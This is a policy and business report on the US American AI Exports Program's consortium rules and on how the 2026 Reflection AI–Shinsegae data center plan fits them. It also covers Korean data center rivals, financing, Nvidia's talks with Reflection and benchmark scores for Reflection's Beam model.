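On 16 March, the day of the Reflection–Shinsegae signing, the Department of Commerce (2026) announced that it would take applications from two kinds of consortium. A pre-set consortium is a standing team that offers every layer of the AI stack and does not need a buyer when it applies. If Commerce approves it, American officials add its package to a "menu" they show foreign governments and companies. An on-demand consortium forms for one deal and has to supply only the layers that deal requires.

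From 1 April to 30 June, Commerce accepted applications only from pre-set consortia. It left the rules for on-demand consortia to later notices. In November 2026 it set the 30th of that month as the opening date for on-demand applications, Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. By then the administration had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI.

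### What a pre-set consortium has to offer

The rules for pre-set consortia are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A package must include products or services in five layers:

1. AI hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. data pipelines and labeling systems, which collect, clean and mark up the data that models learn from
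3. AI models and systems
4. security measures for those models and systems
5. applications for particular sectors or tasks, such as healthcare or software engineering

A later sale may use only some of these layers, but the consortium must be able to supply all five. Commerce promised to interpret the definitions "expansively", so a company with a modest labeling tool could probably satisfy the second layer. A consortium can have any number of members and any legal form, but the company that provides the largest share of each layer by value must be a member.

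One member, called the anchor, leads the consortium and submits its proposal. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States, and it cannot be a subsidiary of a foreign company. It must also affirm that it has experience selling products or services internationally and can manage delivery in several countries. Commerce did not set a minimum number of countries, years or customers.

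#### Hardware content

Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 percent of the value of its hardware is American. The presumption applies only to the first layer, so American software cannot make up for foreign servers.

A consortium that reaches 51 percent can still be denied designation for other reasons. Commerce can designate one that falls short anyway, or ask it to adjust its package. The presumption mainly determines how much an applicant has to explain.

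#### Model ownership

The rules for models are stricter. American persons or companies must own and control at least 51 percent of any company that owns a model's intellectual property. No "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, may own or control that company through a voting or ownership interest. Commerce used the phrase "majority interest" for most other members but omitted "majority" for model owners, so a smaller Chinese stake that gave some control might be enough to disqualify one.

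Open-weight models have an easier route into the program because anyone can download them. A qualifying American company may build a package around an open-weight model owned by a company from a friendly country, as long as the American company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. A French model could enter the program this way, but a Chinese one could not, because Commerce will not designate any consortium that uses open-weight models developed by companies from countries of concern, whoever deploys them. The rules do not settle whether an American company could offer a model it made by retraining Chinese weights.

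#### Chinese suppliers and foreign champions

Companies from countries of concern cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners. But Commerce requires applicants to disclose any hardware products that such companies provide, which would be pointless if the rules excluded every Chinese part. The most likely explanation is that Commerce bans Chinese companies as partners but allows some Chinese components if applicants disclose them.

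Companies from other foreign countries may join as ordinary members. A foreign company can also provide the AI model, or most of the hardware by value, if Commerce accepts it as a "National Champion Enterprise". Commerce reserves this status for exceptional cases and must find that the company's participation serves American interests. The status covers only packages for the company's home country, so a Korean champion could provide the model or most of the hardware in a package for South Korea but not in one for Vietnam.

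### What designation brings, and what it would be worth here

The government adds a designated package to its menu, and the package's members may then get introductions to foreign officials, a place at program events, priority review of their export license applications, and referrals to federal lenders. Commerce promises "one or more" of these benefits, and only when officials judge that they serve American interests. It does not guarantee a license, a loan, any particular form of advocacy, or a customer.

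The promise of financing weakened over time. In July 2025, Trump wrote that selected packages would get priority access to federal financing tools, and told agencies to use those tools as far as the law allowed. In March 2026, Commerce said approved consortia "may" receive prioritized access to federal credit. The April rules offer only "priority routing" of referrals, which means Commerce quickly passes a request to the lender, who applies its usual standards. After applications had closed, the program's website, the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, still advertised "priority access to federal financing".

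In deciding whether to designate a proposal, Commerce considers whether it meets the rules, advances the aims of the executive order, is safe for national security and has adequate cybersecurity. It does not rank proposals, and it set no limit on the number it could approve. Commerce's *FAQs* give examples of problems that could cause an application to fail, such as a consortium being unable to confirm its ownership, or a person connected with a member being under criminal investigation over export controls.

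Priority license review would probably be the least useful benefit for the Korean project. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November 2026, introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on to others. South Korea is not on that list, so an ordinary shipment of Nvidia chips for Korean customers would probably not need a license, and there would be no review to speed up.

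The same rule could still affect how the center does business. It restricts chip exports to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, and it requires data centers to check who owns their customers. A Korean cloud service with Nvidia chips would have to make these checks whether or not it belonged to the export program.

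Financing could be worth much more, because Shinsegae took on paying for a project that may cost 10 trillion won or more. A federal loan for American equipment would reduce the amount it had to raise from Korean banks. Introductions to Korean officials might also help with the grid connection and permits. But in March 2026, the companies had no formal status in the program that would have given them priority for a loan or introductions.

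### Was it the program's first deal?

The Korea Times described the partnership as the first under the American AI Exports Program but gave no source. Digital Today more cautiously called it technology cooperation "through" the program. Choi Ae-ri's headline went further than either, calling the project the US government's AI export "No. 1".

If "under the program" means that Commerce had designated the deal, the claim is false. On 16 March Commerce was only announcing its call for proposals, and the application website opened 16 days later. Any application would then have had to pass a completeness check and a review by several departments. Commerce named the first 33 designated consortia in November 2026.

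The releases from the day of the signing also suggest that the deal had no formal place in the program. Commerce did not mention Reflection, Shinsegae or South Korea in its 16 March release about the program. In their joint release, as published by Reflection AI, the companies wrote twice that both governments supported the agreement but never named the export program. Companies that were keen to advertise official backing would surely have mentioned formal status in the program if they had it.

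The data center deal might have had some other formal basis, such as the Technology Prosperity Deal that Kratsios and South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, signed in October 2025. According to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), the two countries promised "coordinated" AI exports and fewer barriers to new ways of hosting data. The agreement gives the project a diplomatic background, but it is between governments and does not admit companies' projects to a Commerce program.

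Commerce's Advocacy Center, which predates the AI export program, can approve official lobbying for an American company competing for a foreign contract. Under its *Policy Requirements for U.S. Advocacy*, the company must face foreign competition, or be likely to, and a foreign government must have some part in the decision. The Shinsegae deal does not clearly meet either condition. Neither company mentioned a foreign rival, and the customer is a private retailer. The policy does cover private buyers whose choices a government can approve or veto, so South Korean officials could count as decision-makers if they were able to block the project. But the companies did not announce that they had applied for this help, and approval would not have made the deal part of the AI program.

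Kratsios's National Champions Initiative is an even less likely basis, because he announced it only a month before the signing and Commerce did not publish the conditions for champions until April.

The best explanation is probably the venue. The companies signed at the National AI Center in San Francisco on the day it opened, and the Department of Commerce's *National AI Center* describes it as the main "gateway" for American companies seeking government help to export AI. Its staff are supposed to connect those companies with trusted foreign buyers. Moksh Jawa, Commerce's chief technology officer, later said the order creating the export program had inspired the center, MeriTalk reported. A reporter who watched the Commerce Secretary go from the opening to the signing could reasonably have concluded that the deal belonged to the program.

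The Korea Times' wording was accurate in a loose sense. The program had existed since the previous October, its officials promoted American AI abroad, and this may have been the first large deal they celebrated at the new center. But the wording also implied a status that Commerce had not given anyone in March 2026. The project was a private agreement that the Commerce Secretary had publicly endorsed.

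### The deal layer by layer

Reflection and Shinsegae had not submitted a proposal in March, so they did not have to meet the rules. Comparing their plan with the five layers still shows how much of an American AI package they had put together.

| Layer | What the companies announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware and infrastructure | Nvidia GPUs through Reflection; land, building and power from Shinsegae | The number and type of chips; the makers of the servers, storage and networking |
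| 2. Data pipelines and labeling | Nothing specific | Who would collect, clean and label Korean data |
| 3. Models | Reflection's open-weight models | Which models, and when they would be ready |
| 4. Security | General promises | The measures, the standards and the company responsible |
| 5. Applications | AI for Shinsegae's own retail business | Products for banks, ministries and other outside customers |

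The first layer is the most complete, but it may still lack a required member. Nvidia, or whichever company assembled its chips into servers, would probably provide the largest share of the hardware by value. A pre-set consortium would have to include that company as a member, but neither Nvidia nor a server maker signed the memorandum. Commerce expects members to have agreements with one another about taking part, so a promise by Reflection to obtain the chips might not be enough.

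The rules for models are difficult for Reflection to meet because it had none to show. The ownership test should be easier to pass. The investors who put $2 billion into the company at an $8 billion valuation could have bought at most about a quarter of it, and Nvidia, one of the largest of them, is American. But Reflection is private and does not have to publish a list of its owners, so outsiders cannot confirm that Americans hold 51 percent.

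The planned joint venture could complicate this. If Shinsegae held most of the venture's shares, and the venture retrained a Reflection model on Korean text and owned the result, the Korean model's owner would be majority Korean-owned. Reflection could still qualify the model under the open-weight rule by deploying, securing and supporting it. If the companies kept the retrained weights private, they would need the exception for foreign champions.

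The applications became clearer in April, when the companies named six retail uses, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Pursuing Retail Business with U.S. AI Firm Reflection AI*: sourcing, ordering, pricing, logistics, inventory and customer management. These are specific enough for the program's fifth layer, which covers applications for a particular sector. The center was also supposed to serve Korean hospitals and ministries, for which these applications are less useful.

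The companies had said little about the data and security layers. Reflection promised "full-stack engineering", and its engineers may well have intended to build the data pipelines and protect the system themselves. But applicants to the program must describe their security measures and the American or comparable cybersecurity standards those measures would meet. The companies' assurance that South Korea could use advanced AI "without sacrificing sovereignty or security" falls far short of that requirement. They used "full-stack" to describe their ambition to offer a complete service, and did not claim to have filled each of Commerce's five layers.

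Applicants must also explain who will build, own and operate the infrastructure. Press reports in March gave conflicting accounts of who would operate the Korean center.

#### Could Reflection have been the anchor?

Shinsegae could not lead a consortium because the anchor must be American. Reflection, a startup based in New York, appears to meet the conditions on nationality, but it is less clear that it has the required international experience. The company was two years old and had not published a model, and the Korean center was still a plan. Its founders had worked at Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but the company itself must have the experience.

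Reflection might have passed anyway. Commerce asks an anchor only to "affirm" its experience, and a startup could point to almost any service it had provided abroad. The condition also has a drafting error. It requires the anchor to be able to manage delivery in several countries "for that layer" without identifying a layer, so an applicant could not be sure whether its experience had to be in chips, models or something else. If officials had taken a strict view, Nvidia would have been a much safer anchor because it has sold chips around the world for decades.

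### A hypothetical hardware bill

The 51 percent presumption is hard to apply to AI hardware because American companies design most of the valuable parts but foreign factories make them. Companies in Taiwan manufacture most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and much of the memory in them comes from South Korea.

The example below splits a hypothetical $100 hardware bill into round numbers to show how the test works. It does not estimate the cost of the Shinsegae center.

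| Item | Price | Paid to foreign suppliers | Left with American companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $65 | $18 ($9 for chipmaking in Taiwan, $9 for Korean memory) | $47 |
| Other server parts and assembly | $15 | $15 | $0 |
| Networking equipment | $12 | $6 | $6 |
| Storage | $8 | $5 | $3 |
| Total | $100 | $44 | $56 |

Commerce's guidelines for its ordinary export services suggest one way to count. In a 2009 version, the U.S. Commercial Service took the price of a product as it leaves the factory and subtracted whatever foreign suppliers had contributed. By that method the American content is

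$100 − $44 = $56, or 56 percent,

and the package passes. It passes even though every chip in this example comes from Taiwan, because most of the price of a GPU goes to Nvidia for its design work and profit.

In the program's rules, Commerce defined American content more narrowly, as value "originating from U.S.-based manufacturing", which includes the costs of American parts, assembly and related services. A company could argue that chip design is a related service, but profit is harder to describe as a cost. If, for example, $41 of the $56 were profit and the other $15 paid for design and engineering in the United States, the American content would be 15 percent, counting only those costs. It would be zero if an official counted only work in American factories, because none of this equipment comes from one.

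The same servers could therefore count as 56, 15 or 0 percent American, depending on the method. Commerce probably intended something close to the generous method, because it referred applicants to the Commercial Service's guidelines and because nearly every package with Nvidia chips would miss the presumption under a strict method. A careful applicant would still want Commerce to confirm this in writing.

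Even the generous method leaves only a small margin. Suppose a memory shortage raises the cost of the Korean memory in the GPUs from $9 to $15. If Nvidia keeps its price the same, its own share falls by $6 and the American content drops to 50 percent, just below the line. If Nvidia charges the customer $6 more, the American content is $56 of $106, or about 53 percent, and the package still passes. In both cases, American export rules would count the memory as foreign content, even though the customer is South Korean.

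If Nvidia moved $5 of the chipmaking from Taiwan to a factory in Arizona, the American content would rise slightly, to 61 percent.

The building could matter more than any of this. Commerce's website includes data centers and cooling systems in the first layer, whereas the published rules speak of AI hardware and "related infrastructure" without mentioning either. Add $30 for a building and cooling equipment from Korean companies, and the American content becomes

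56 ÷ 130 ≈ 43 percent.

In this example, the consortium would fall below 51 percent if it included more than $9.80 of Korean construction. Shinsegae is supposed to provide the building, so Reflection would have good reason to leave the building out of the package and count only the equipment it sends to Korea.

### Which kind of consortium would fit

An on-demand consortium would suit the deal best. Reflection already had a Korean partner and a specific project, and it would not have needed to add a labeling service just to cover all five layers. But Commerce was not taking on-demand applications in March 2026 and did not plan to start for more than eight months.

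The companies might face a further condition by then. Commerce wrote in its March release that an on-demand consortium responds to an opportunity "identified by the Program". According to accounts of how the deal began, Laskin himself brought the idea to Chung. Commerce later wrote on its website only of a "specific, identified export opportunity", which leaves room for companies to find their own.

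Reflection could also have joined a pre-set consortium between April and June. That would have added a package to the government's menu for other buyers, possibly including some in South Korea. It would not have made the Shinsegae memorandum a designated deal, because Commerce approves pre-set packages for general use, without needing to know the buyers.

An on-demand application would concern a particular sale, so the companies would first have to settle who the foreign buyer is. If Reflection sells equipment and models to the joint venture, the venture is the buyer and the exporters are American. If the venture instead rents cloud service to Korean companies, a business that Shinsegae may largely own provides a big part of the first layer. In that case, if Commerce applied its pre-set rules to on-demand consortia, the companies might have to ask it to accept the venture as a National Champion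 Enterprise. Shinsegae and Reflection had not announced how they would divide the shares, so it was impossible to tell in March whether they would need this exception.

Finally, Commerce would have to decide that designating the package served the national interest. Under the pre-set rules, Commerce favors markets where American officials can influence a buyer's choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern. An applicant must name the foreign competition. Reflection would have had trouble here, because neither company said that Shinsegae had considered a Chinese supplier, and the other AI company Shinsegae is known to have talked to, OpenAI, is also American. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned against using the program to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Commerce can still designate a package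 for a market without a Chinese rival, but it would need other reasons, such as the value of the American equipment or the benefits of a closer alliance.

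## What has happened since March 2026

After the signing in San Francisco, the export program progressed faster than the Korean data center project. By early December, the Commerce Department had designated its first 33 consortia and begun taking applications for individual deals. As far as is known, Reflection and Shinsegae had not yet formed the joint venture they had promised by the end of the year.

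### From 78 applications to 33 consortia

Commerce stopped accepting applications from pre-set consortia on 30 June. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), published six days later, reports that companies had submitted 78. These applications are good evidence that American companies wanted the government's support, but poor evidence of foreign demand, because a pre-set consortium does not need a buyer.

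The Department of Commerce took longer to decide than it had planned. In its guidance for applicants, it said it intended to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and to decide within 60 calendar days after that. For a complete application that arrived on the last day for applications, the two periods would have ended around 19 September. Commerce announced its choices on 16 November, about eight weeks later. Missing documents may account for some of the delay, because the 60 days start only once officials consider a proposal complete.

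If each consortium came from one application, Commerce had approved 42 percent of the applications by then. Some of the other 45 may still be approved. Stan described the 33 as the first group, so officials may still be reviewing others, and a rejected applicant can submit a revised proposal. Commerce also labels the window that closed in June "Round 1" on the program's website, which suggests that it plans another round.

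The 33 consortia have only 19 anchor members between them, because several companies lead more than one. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) names four of the anchors: Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. Salesforce, which sells business software, confirmed that it was another three days after the announcement. These are large companies with many foreign customers, so they would have had no trouble affirming the international experience that Commerce asks of an anchor.

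Salesforce's package is an example of what Commerce approved. As Stan describes it, the package runs on Salesforce's own cloud system and uses its Informatica software to manage data. Customers can build AI agents on models from Salesforce or other companies. Nearly all of this existed before the program did, and Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If the company signs a contract with another foreign ministry next year, it will be hard to tell whether designation was the reason.

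Designation also falls short of an export because, as IANS points out, it does not come with a contract. The figure of 33 is therefore the number of offers the government is prepared to promote, and it cannot yet show how much American AI the program has helped to sell.

The program's new name has caused some confusion but seems to have changed little else. Commerce was using "SI" by early October, when the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) used it for the San Francisco center where Reflection and Shinsegae had signed. The page's photograph was still labeled "National AI Center". The designated packages still had to cover the same five layers.

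### Whether Reflection or the Korean deal has a place in the program

The press reports on the designations mention five anchors, and Reflection is not one of them. It is not known whether Reflection leads one of the other consortia or belongs to one as an ordinary member, or whether any of the 33 packages was designed for South Korea.

Reflection probably did not supply the model for a designated package, because applications closed on 30 June and the company released its first model, Beam, on 5 October. It could still have joined a consortium as an engineering partner or built a package around another company's open-weight model, but neither would have given the Shinsegae project a status of its own.

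The on-demand route is the one that suits the Korean deal, and Commerce planned to open it on 30 November. It is not known whether Reflection and Shinsegae have applied. They would have had little time to do so by early December, and companies do not have to announce an application. If Commerce keeps to the review times in its guidance, a decision on a complete proposal submitted on the first day could take until mid-February 2027. The companies would also have to settle the structure of the joint venture first.

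Reflection has a Korean partner that wants the technology, but so far it has no known designation. The Microsoft and Salesforce consortia have been designated, which gives them the government's formal backing, though they are not required to have a customer, at least for their standing packages.

The menu may even create competition for the Shinsegae center. The center is meant to attract Korean banks, hospitals and ministries, and American diplomats in Seoul can now offer the same institutions up to 33 other packages. If a Korean ministry signed a contract with Microsoft instead, Commerce would count it as a success for American AI, even though Shinsegae would have lost a customer.

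### The joint venture and the site

The clearest recent account of the project's progress dates from September, when Chung Yong-jin attended the launch of the Foundry School in Washington. 김 (2026) reported in a ZDNet Korea article on the event, *정용진, 美 ‘AI 공급망 동맹’ 무대에…신세계 협력 확대*, that the companies were working on setting up the joint venture and choosing a site. Nearly six months after the signing, they had not completed either of these first two steps.

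Korean newspapers still described the project as a plan in November and December. A 19 November profile of Chung by No presented the March agreement as the first of several deals he had made during the year. On 4 December, Edaily's *신세계, ‘아마존 창업자’ 베이조스 AI 기업에 투자…신사업 속도* (2026) reported that Shinsegae was pursuing the data center alongside investments in foreign technology companies. There is no known announcement from this period of a joint venture, site, grid connection, building permit or chip order.

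When Edaily's article appeared, the companies had less than four weeks left to form the joint venture by the end of the year, as they had promised in March. They could still do so, because founding a company requires little more than an agreement on shares, money and management. The partners could register one in December and choose the land later, but this would not bring construction much closer.

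According to No, Shinsegae's property company formed a $500 million joint venture in July with another American partner, the developer OKO Group. Shinsegae knows the property business well, and a data center that may cost 10 trillion won raises harder questions, such as who owns the chips and who bears the loss if customers do not come. But the OKO deal suggests that the delay is specific to the data center, since Shinsegae can evidently complete an agreement with an American company within months.

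Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's computing services company, is a fairer comparison. It signed a memorandum with the city of Gumi and the surrounding province in January 2026, the city approved its data center in late August, and construction began on 2 November, according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi*. At the same pace of about ten months from memorandum to groundbreaking, Shinsegae would start building in January 2027. But Samsung SDS had the advantage of 30 years of experience with data centers, a project about a quarter of the size, and a local government that was a party to its memorandum. Reflection and Shinsegae signed only with each other, so they still had to get a local government's support.

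### Who would pay for it

The Korean business press has become concerned about Shinsegae's ability to finance the project, partly because the group is splitting in two. Chung Yong-jin is to keep the side built around the supermarket company E-mart, while his sister, Chung Yoo-kyung, takes the department stores. The separation was in its final stages by mid-November, according to *계열분리 앞둔 정용진 회장···AI·호텔·할리우드 담고 '탈유통' 승부* (선, 2026).

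The split matters because the department stores are much more profitable than E-mart. 선 reports that in the first nine months of 2026, E-mart had four times the department store company's sales but only about a third of its operating profit. The data center is part of Chung's plans, so the less profitable E-mart half of the group will have to fund it.

Chung also has expensive plans for entertainment and hotels. In the Newspim article *정용진의 '12조 베팅', AI·콘텐츠·호텔로…이마트 자금력이 시험대*, 김 (2026) put the total for these and AI at 12 trillion won and said the spending would test E-mart's financial strength. If that total includes the 10 trillion won that DigitalToday reported for the data center, the center accounts for most of it.

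E-mart could not pay such a sum out of its profits. 선 reports that the group wants to raise 1 trillion won of a planned 1.4 trillion from outside, and warns of the burden of repaying it. The 1.4 trillion won may be for the data center, other ventures or both. Even if all of it went to the data center, it would cover only about a seventh of the reported cost. That might be enough for a first phase, but the group would have to find the rest later.

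The cost of the Gumi project helps to show what the money has to buy. Samsung SDS announced an investment of 427.3 billion won for 60 megawatts, which is

427.3 ÷ 60 ≈ 7.1 billion won per megawatt.

Shinsegae's reported 10 trillion won for 250 megawatts comes to 40 billion won per megawatt, more than five times as much. The most likely explanation is that Samsung's figure leaves out most of the chips. Nam reports that some customers in Gumi will install their own GPUs, and 7.1 billion won would not buy enough Nvidia racks to use a megawatt. At Samsung's rate, 250 megawatts of building, power equipment and cooling would cost

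250 × 7.1 ≈ 1,780 billion won, or about 1.8 trillion.

On that estimate, more than 8 trillion of the 10 trillion won would go to computing equipment. The calculation is rough because Samsung's building may include room for expansion, and a center designed for denser racks may cost more to cool. Still, it suggests that Shinsegae could afford the building, which resembles its property business, much more easily than the chips.

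Naver has solved this problem by having an investor buy the chips. On 27 October it disclosed that it had signed a final contract with Brookfield, three months after announcing the nonbinding version. *네이버, 브룩필드와 90억달러 AI 인프라 계약…AI 팩토리 본격 추진* (변, 2026) reports that Brookfield will set up a separate company for the project and invest up to $9 billion in GPUs and data center facilities. The contract also met the last condition for Nvidia's $1 billion investment in Naver.

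Shinsegae could look for a similar investor. Lenders to such a project usually want customers who have committed to pay for the computing power over several years. Naver needs GPUs for its own search engine, shopping service and AI models. E-mart would use AI for deliveries and inventory, but it would need only a small fraction of 250 megawatts. The joint venture would therefore depend on outside customers, and the companies have not announced any.

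The exchange rate has moved in Shinsegae's favor. Nam's article converts 60 trillion won to $44.6 billion, or about 1,345 won to the dollar, compared with about 1,500 in March. Chips priced in dollars therefore cost a Korean buyer about 10 percent less than they did at the signing. That saves hundreds of billions of won on a bill of several trillion, but the project would still need a lender.

#### Shinsegae's investment in its partner

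Pacific Alliance Ventures, a US venture capital firm affiliated with Shinsegae's E-mart, has already invested in Reflection AI, according to Sina Finance's *韩国新世界集团投资贝索斯旗下AI初创公司Prometheus* (2026), which summarized a report in South Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper. It has also invested in Prometheus, an AI startup co-founded by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and in the chip company Groq. The report gives neither the date nor the size of the Reflection investment.

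The investment gives Shinsegae a second reason to want the partnership to succeed, since a large Korean project could raise the value of Reflection's shares. It also makes Shinsegae's choice of Reflection weaker evidence that American AI appeals to foreign buyers, because a retailer that owns shares in a supplier has a reason to pick it besides the quality of its products. If Shinsegae invested after March, however, the investment may only show that it was satisfied with its partner.

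### Nvidia's talks with Reflection

On 10 October, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it. Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) said the talks were at an early stage and could produce an agreement within weeks or end without one. Reflection declined to comment. No agreement was known eight weeks later.

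*Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's source, Nvidia might increase its investment in Reflection or offer it computing power, and the two companies had not agreed on terms. The Bloomberg and Financial Times accounts both rely on unnamed people. Both say Nvidia was considering a larger commitment, but only the Financial Times reported that it might buy Reflection.

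Nvidia had already invested $800 million in Reflection, whose valuation had since risen. In April, Laskin told CNBC that the startup was raising money at a valuation of $25 billion, not counting the new investment. That was about three times its valuation in October 2025. Buying Reflection at that valuation would cost Nvidia nearly twice the $12.93 billion it agreed in September to pay for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

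The consequences for Shinsegae would depend on the kind of deal. Further investment or a supply of chips would change the least. Reflection would remain independent, have more to spend, and find it easier to keep its promise to obtain GPUs for South Korea. But it has other uses for the money. Constantin notes that Reflection has signed contracts for computing power with Elon Musk's SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius. Unlike the Korean memorandum, these are firm commitments, so new chips would not necessarily go to South Korea first.

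If Nvidia bought Reflection outright, Shinsegae's partner would belong to one of the world's richest companies, and lenders would worry less about whether Reflection could survive until the data center opened. The project would also more easily satisfy the export program's rules on anchors and hardware suppliers.

But Nvidia would then have interests in two competing Korean data centers. It has agreed to invest in Naver, whose Sejong center will compete with Shinsegae's for many of the same customers. Nvidia sells GPUs to both in any case, and it might see no reason to spend money and engineers on a second center when Naver's already has a site and financing. The memorandum would probably not keep Nvidia from dropping the Shinsegae project.

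A purchase would also limit how sovereign the center could be. While Nvidia and Reflection are separate companies, a Korean operator unhappy with one could at least negotiate with the other. After a purchase, the operator would depend on a single company for the two most important layers, the chips and the models. Open weights would reduce this dependence for the models but not for the chips.

The worst outcome for Shinsegae would be what the Financial Times called an "acqui-hire", in which Nvidia would hire Reflection's staff and license its technology without buying the company. Nvidia struck a licensing deal with Groq, whose chief executive and chief operating officer then joined Nvidia. If Laskin and his engineers did the same, Shinsegae's memorandum would be with a company that had lost most of the people who could carry it out. *Shinsegae Group, Reflection AI to Build 250MW AI Data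 Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that, under the March plan, Reflection was to design and operate the equipment inside the center. Shinsegae does not have the experience to take over that work.

An acqui-hire might let Nvidia avoid a long review by competition authorities, but Constantin reports that the US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to escape such a review. A full purchase of Reflection could take many months to clear. Shinsegae might then reasonably miss the end-of-year target because it wanted to know who would own its partner before signing a joint venture agreement.

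Shinsegae would also find it awkward to change partners. ZDNet Korea had reported that Shinsegae and OpenAI planned to work together, but in April Shinsegae halted the talks and chose to develop its retail AI with Reflection. If Reflection were sold, Shinsegae's venture firm might profit, but the group would still need someone to design and run a data center.

### Other Korean data centers

Separating AI data center projects into four stages is more useful than treating them all as equally real once announced, as press coverage often does. An announced project has a stated size and a sponsor. A financed one has investors or lenders who are bound by contract to pay. A project under construction has permits and workers on site, and an operating one has customers using its chips. The stages can overlap, because a large company may start building with its own money and borrow later.

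| Project | Capacity | Stage in early December 2026 | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection–Shinsegae, no site named | 250 MW | Announced | None announced |
| Naver, Sejong | 55 MW, expanding to 200 MW | Expansion financed | 2028 |
| Samsung SDS, Gumi | 60 MW, expandable to 120 MW | Under construction | End of 2028 |
| GS Group, Donghae | 1,200 MW, first phase of 2,400 MW | Under construction | 2029 |
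| SK Group and Amazon Web Services, Ulsan | 100 MW | Groundbreaking planned for August 2025 | Operations to begin in 2027 |

The Shinsegae project is the second largest in the table and the least advanced. It is the only one without a site, and its sponsors have not given a completion date. The figures for the other projects come from their sponsors' plans and may not be met either, but investors and local officials can compare progress at those sites with a schedule.

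GS Group's project in Donghae, on the east coast, has pulled furthest ahead of Shinsegae's. GS broke ground on 28 November with President Lee Jae Myung attending, and Korea Pro reports that it chose the area partly for its abundant electricity generation. Shinsegae's 250-megawatt center also has to go where the grid can supply it, which may be far from the cities where the group owns most of its land.

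Naver is the closest rival in size and purpose. It also intends to rent Nvidia chips to Korean companies and calls its infrastructure sovereign. Nvidia says it and Naver want to continue expanding towards a gigawatt. Naver and Shinsegae both had large plans in March, and by the end of October Naver had a binding contract for up to $9 billion.

#### Whether it is still "Korea's largest"

Shinsegae's claim that the center would be the largest in South Korea no longer holds, because GS Group has started building a much larger one. In March, Shinsegae could answer doubts about the claim by saying that Naver's rival expansion was years away, but that answer does not apply to GS Group's site.

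Some press coverage has kept using the description after it stopped being accurate. No's profile still called the center "the largest of its kind in Korea" on 19 November, nine days before the groundbreaking in Donghae. Oladimeji's narrower claim, that it is the country's largest *sovereign* AI facility, may be easier to defend, since 250 megawatts is more than the 200 that Naver has financed. But that claim compares a plan without a site to an expansion with a contract, and it is wrong if Naver's gigawatt plan also counts.

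The title of South Korea's largest planned AI data center has changed hands twice since 2025. SK Group and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud company, held it that year with a 100-megawatt project, according to ComSoc's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea’s largest AI data center*. Shinsegae claimed it nine months later with a plan two and a half times as large, and GS Group passed both before Shinsegae had chosen a site.

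The loss of the title matters less than the competition behind it. If the other four projects in the table open on schedule, they will have a combined capacity of

200 + 60 + 1,200 + 100 = 1,560 megawatts

by the end of 2029. DigitalToday reported that construction of the Shinsegae center would start before 2030. A start near the end of that period would bring it to market after 1,560 megawatts of Korean capacity, more than six times its own, had already begun competing for customers.

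## How the American offer compares with Chinese AI

The Korean center would be a bigger gain for Washington if it took business away from China. Curry reported in March that Reflection was presenting the center as a "bulwark" against the spread of Chinese open models in the region. That description makes sense only if Reflection's models can compete with Chinese ones and Koreans might otherwise have chosen a Chinese product. The evidence differs across the chips South Korea buys, the models its companies use and the choices other countries make.

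When the companies signed, nobody could compare Reflection's models with Chinese ones, because Reflection had not released any. In October it released Beam.

### Beam

Reflection announced Beam on 5 October 2026 and published the weights on 16 October, seven months after the signing. According to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026), the company also released its recipes for post-training, the later stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

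Beam has 501 billion parameters, also called weights, but uses only 23 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). Its "mixture-of-experts" design divides much of the model into smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them. An operator needs enough memory to hold the whole model, but each token takes only as much calculation as it would in a far smaller one.

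Beam's Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying Reflection. Meta released a larger American open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, one day before Beam's weights came out. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reported that a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to that model. Shinsegae and Reflection's joint venture could sell access to Beam without such an agreement, even if Reflection later left the project.

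Reflection trained Beam for four weeks with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Beam made more than 100 million attempts on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. Those chips would draw about 24 megawatts, a tenth of the planned Korean center's capacity, assuming 130 kilowatts per rack of 72 chips and another 25% for cooling and power losses. The finished center could therefore train models like Beam as well as run them.

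### Reflection's own scores

Reflection published Beam's scores alongside those of Chinese models. *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported results from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, and from DeepSWE, a coding test.

| Model | Developer | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
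| Beam | Reflection (US) | 80.1 | 44.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 81.0 | 44.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 88.3 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 90.6 | 74.2 |

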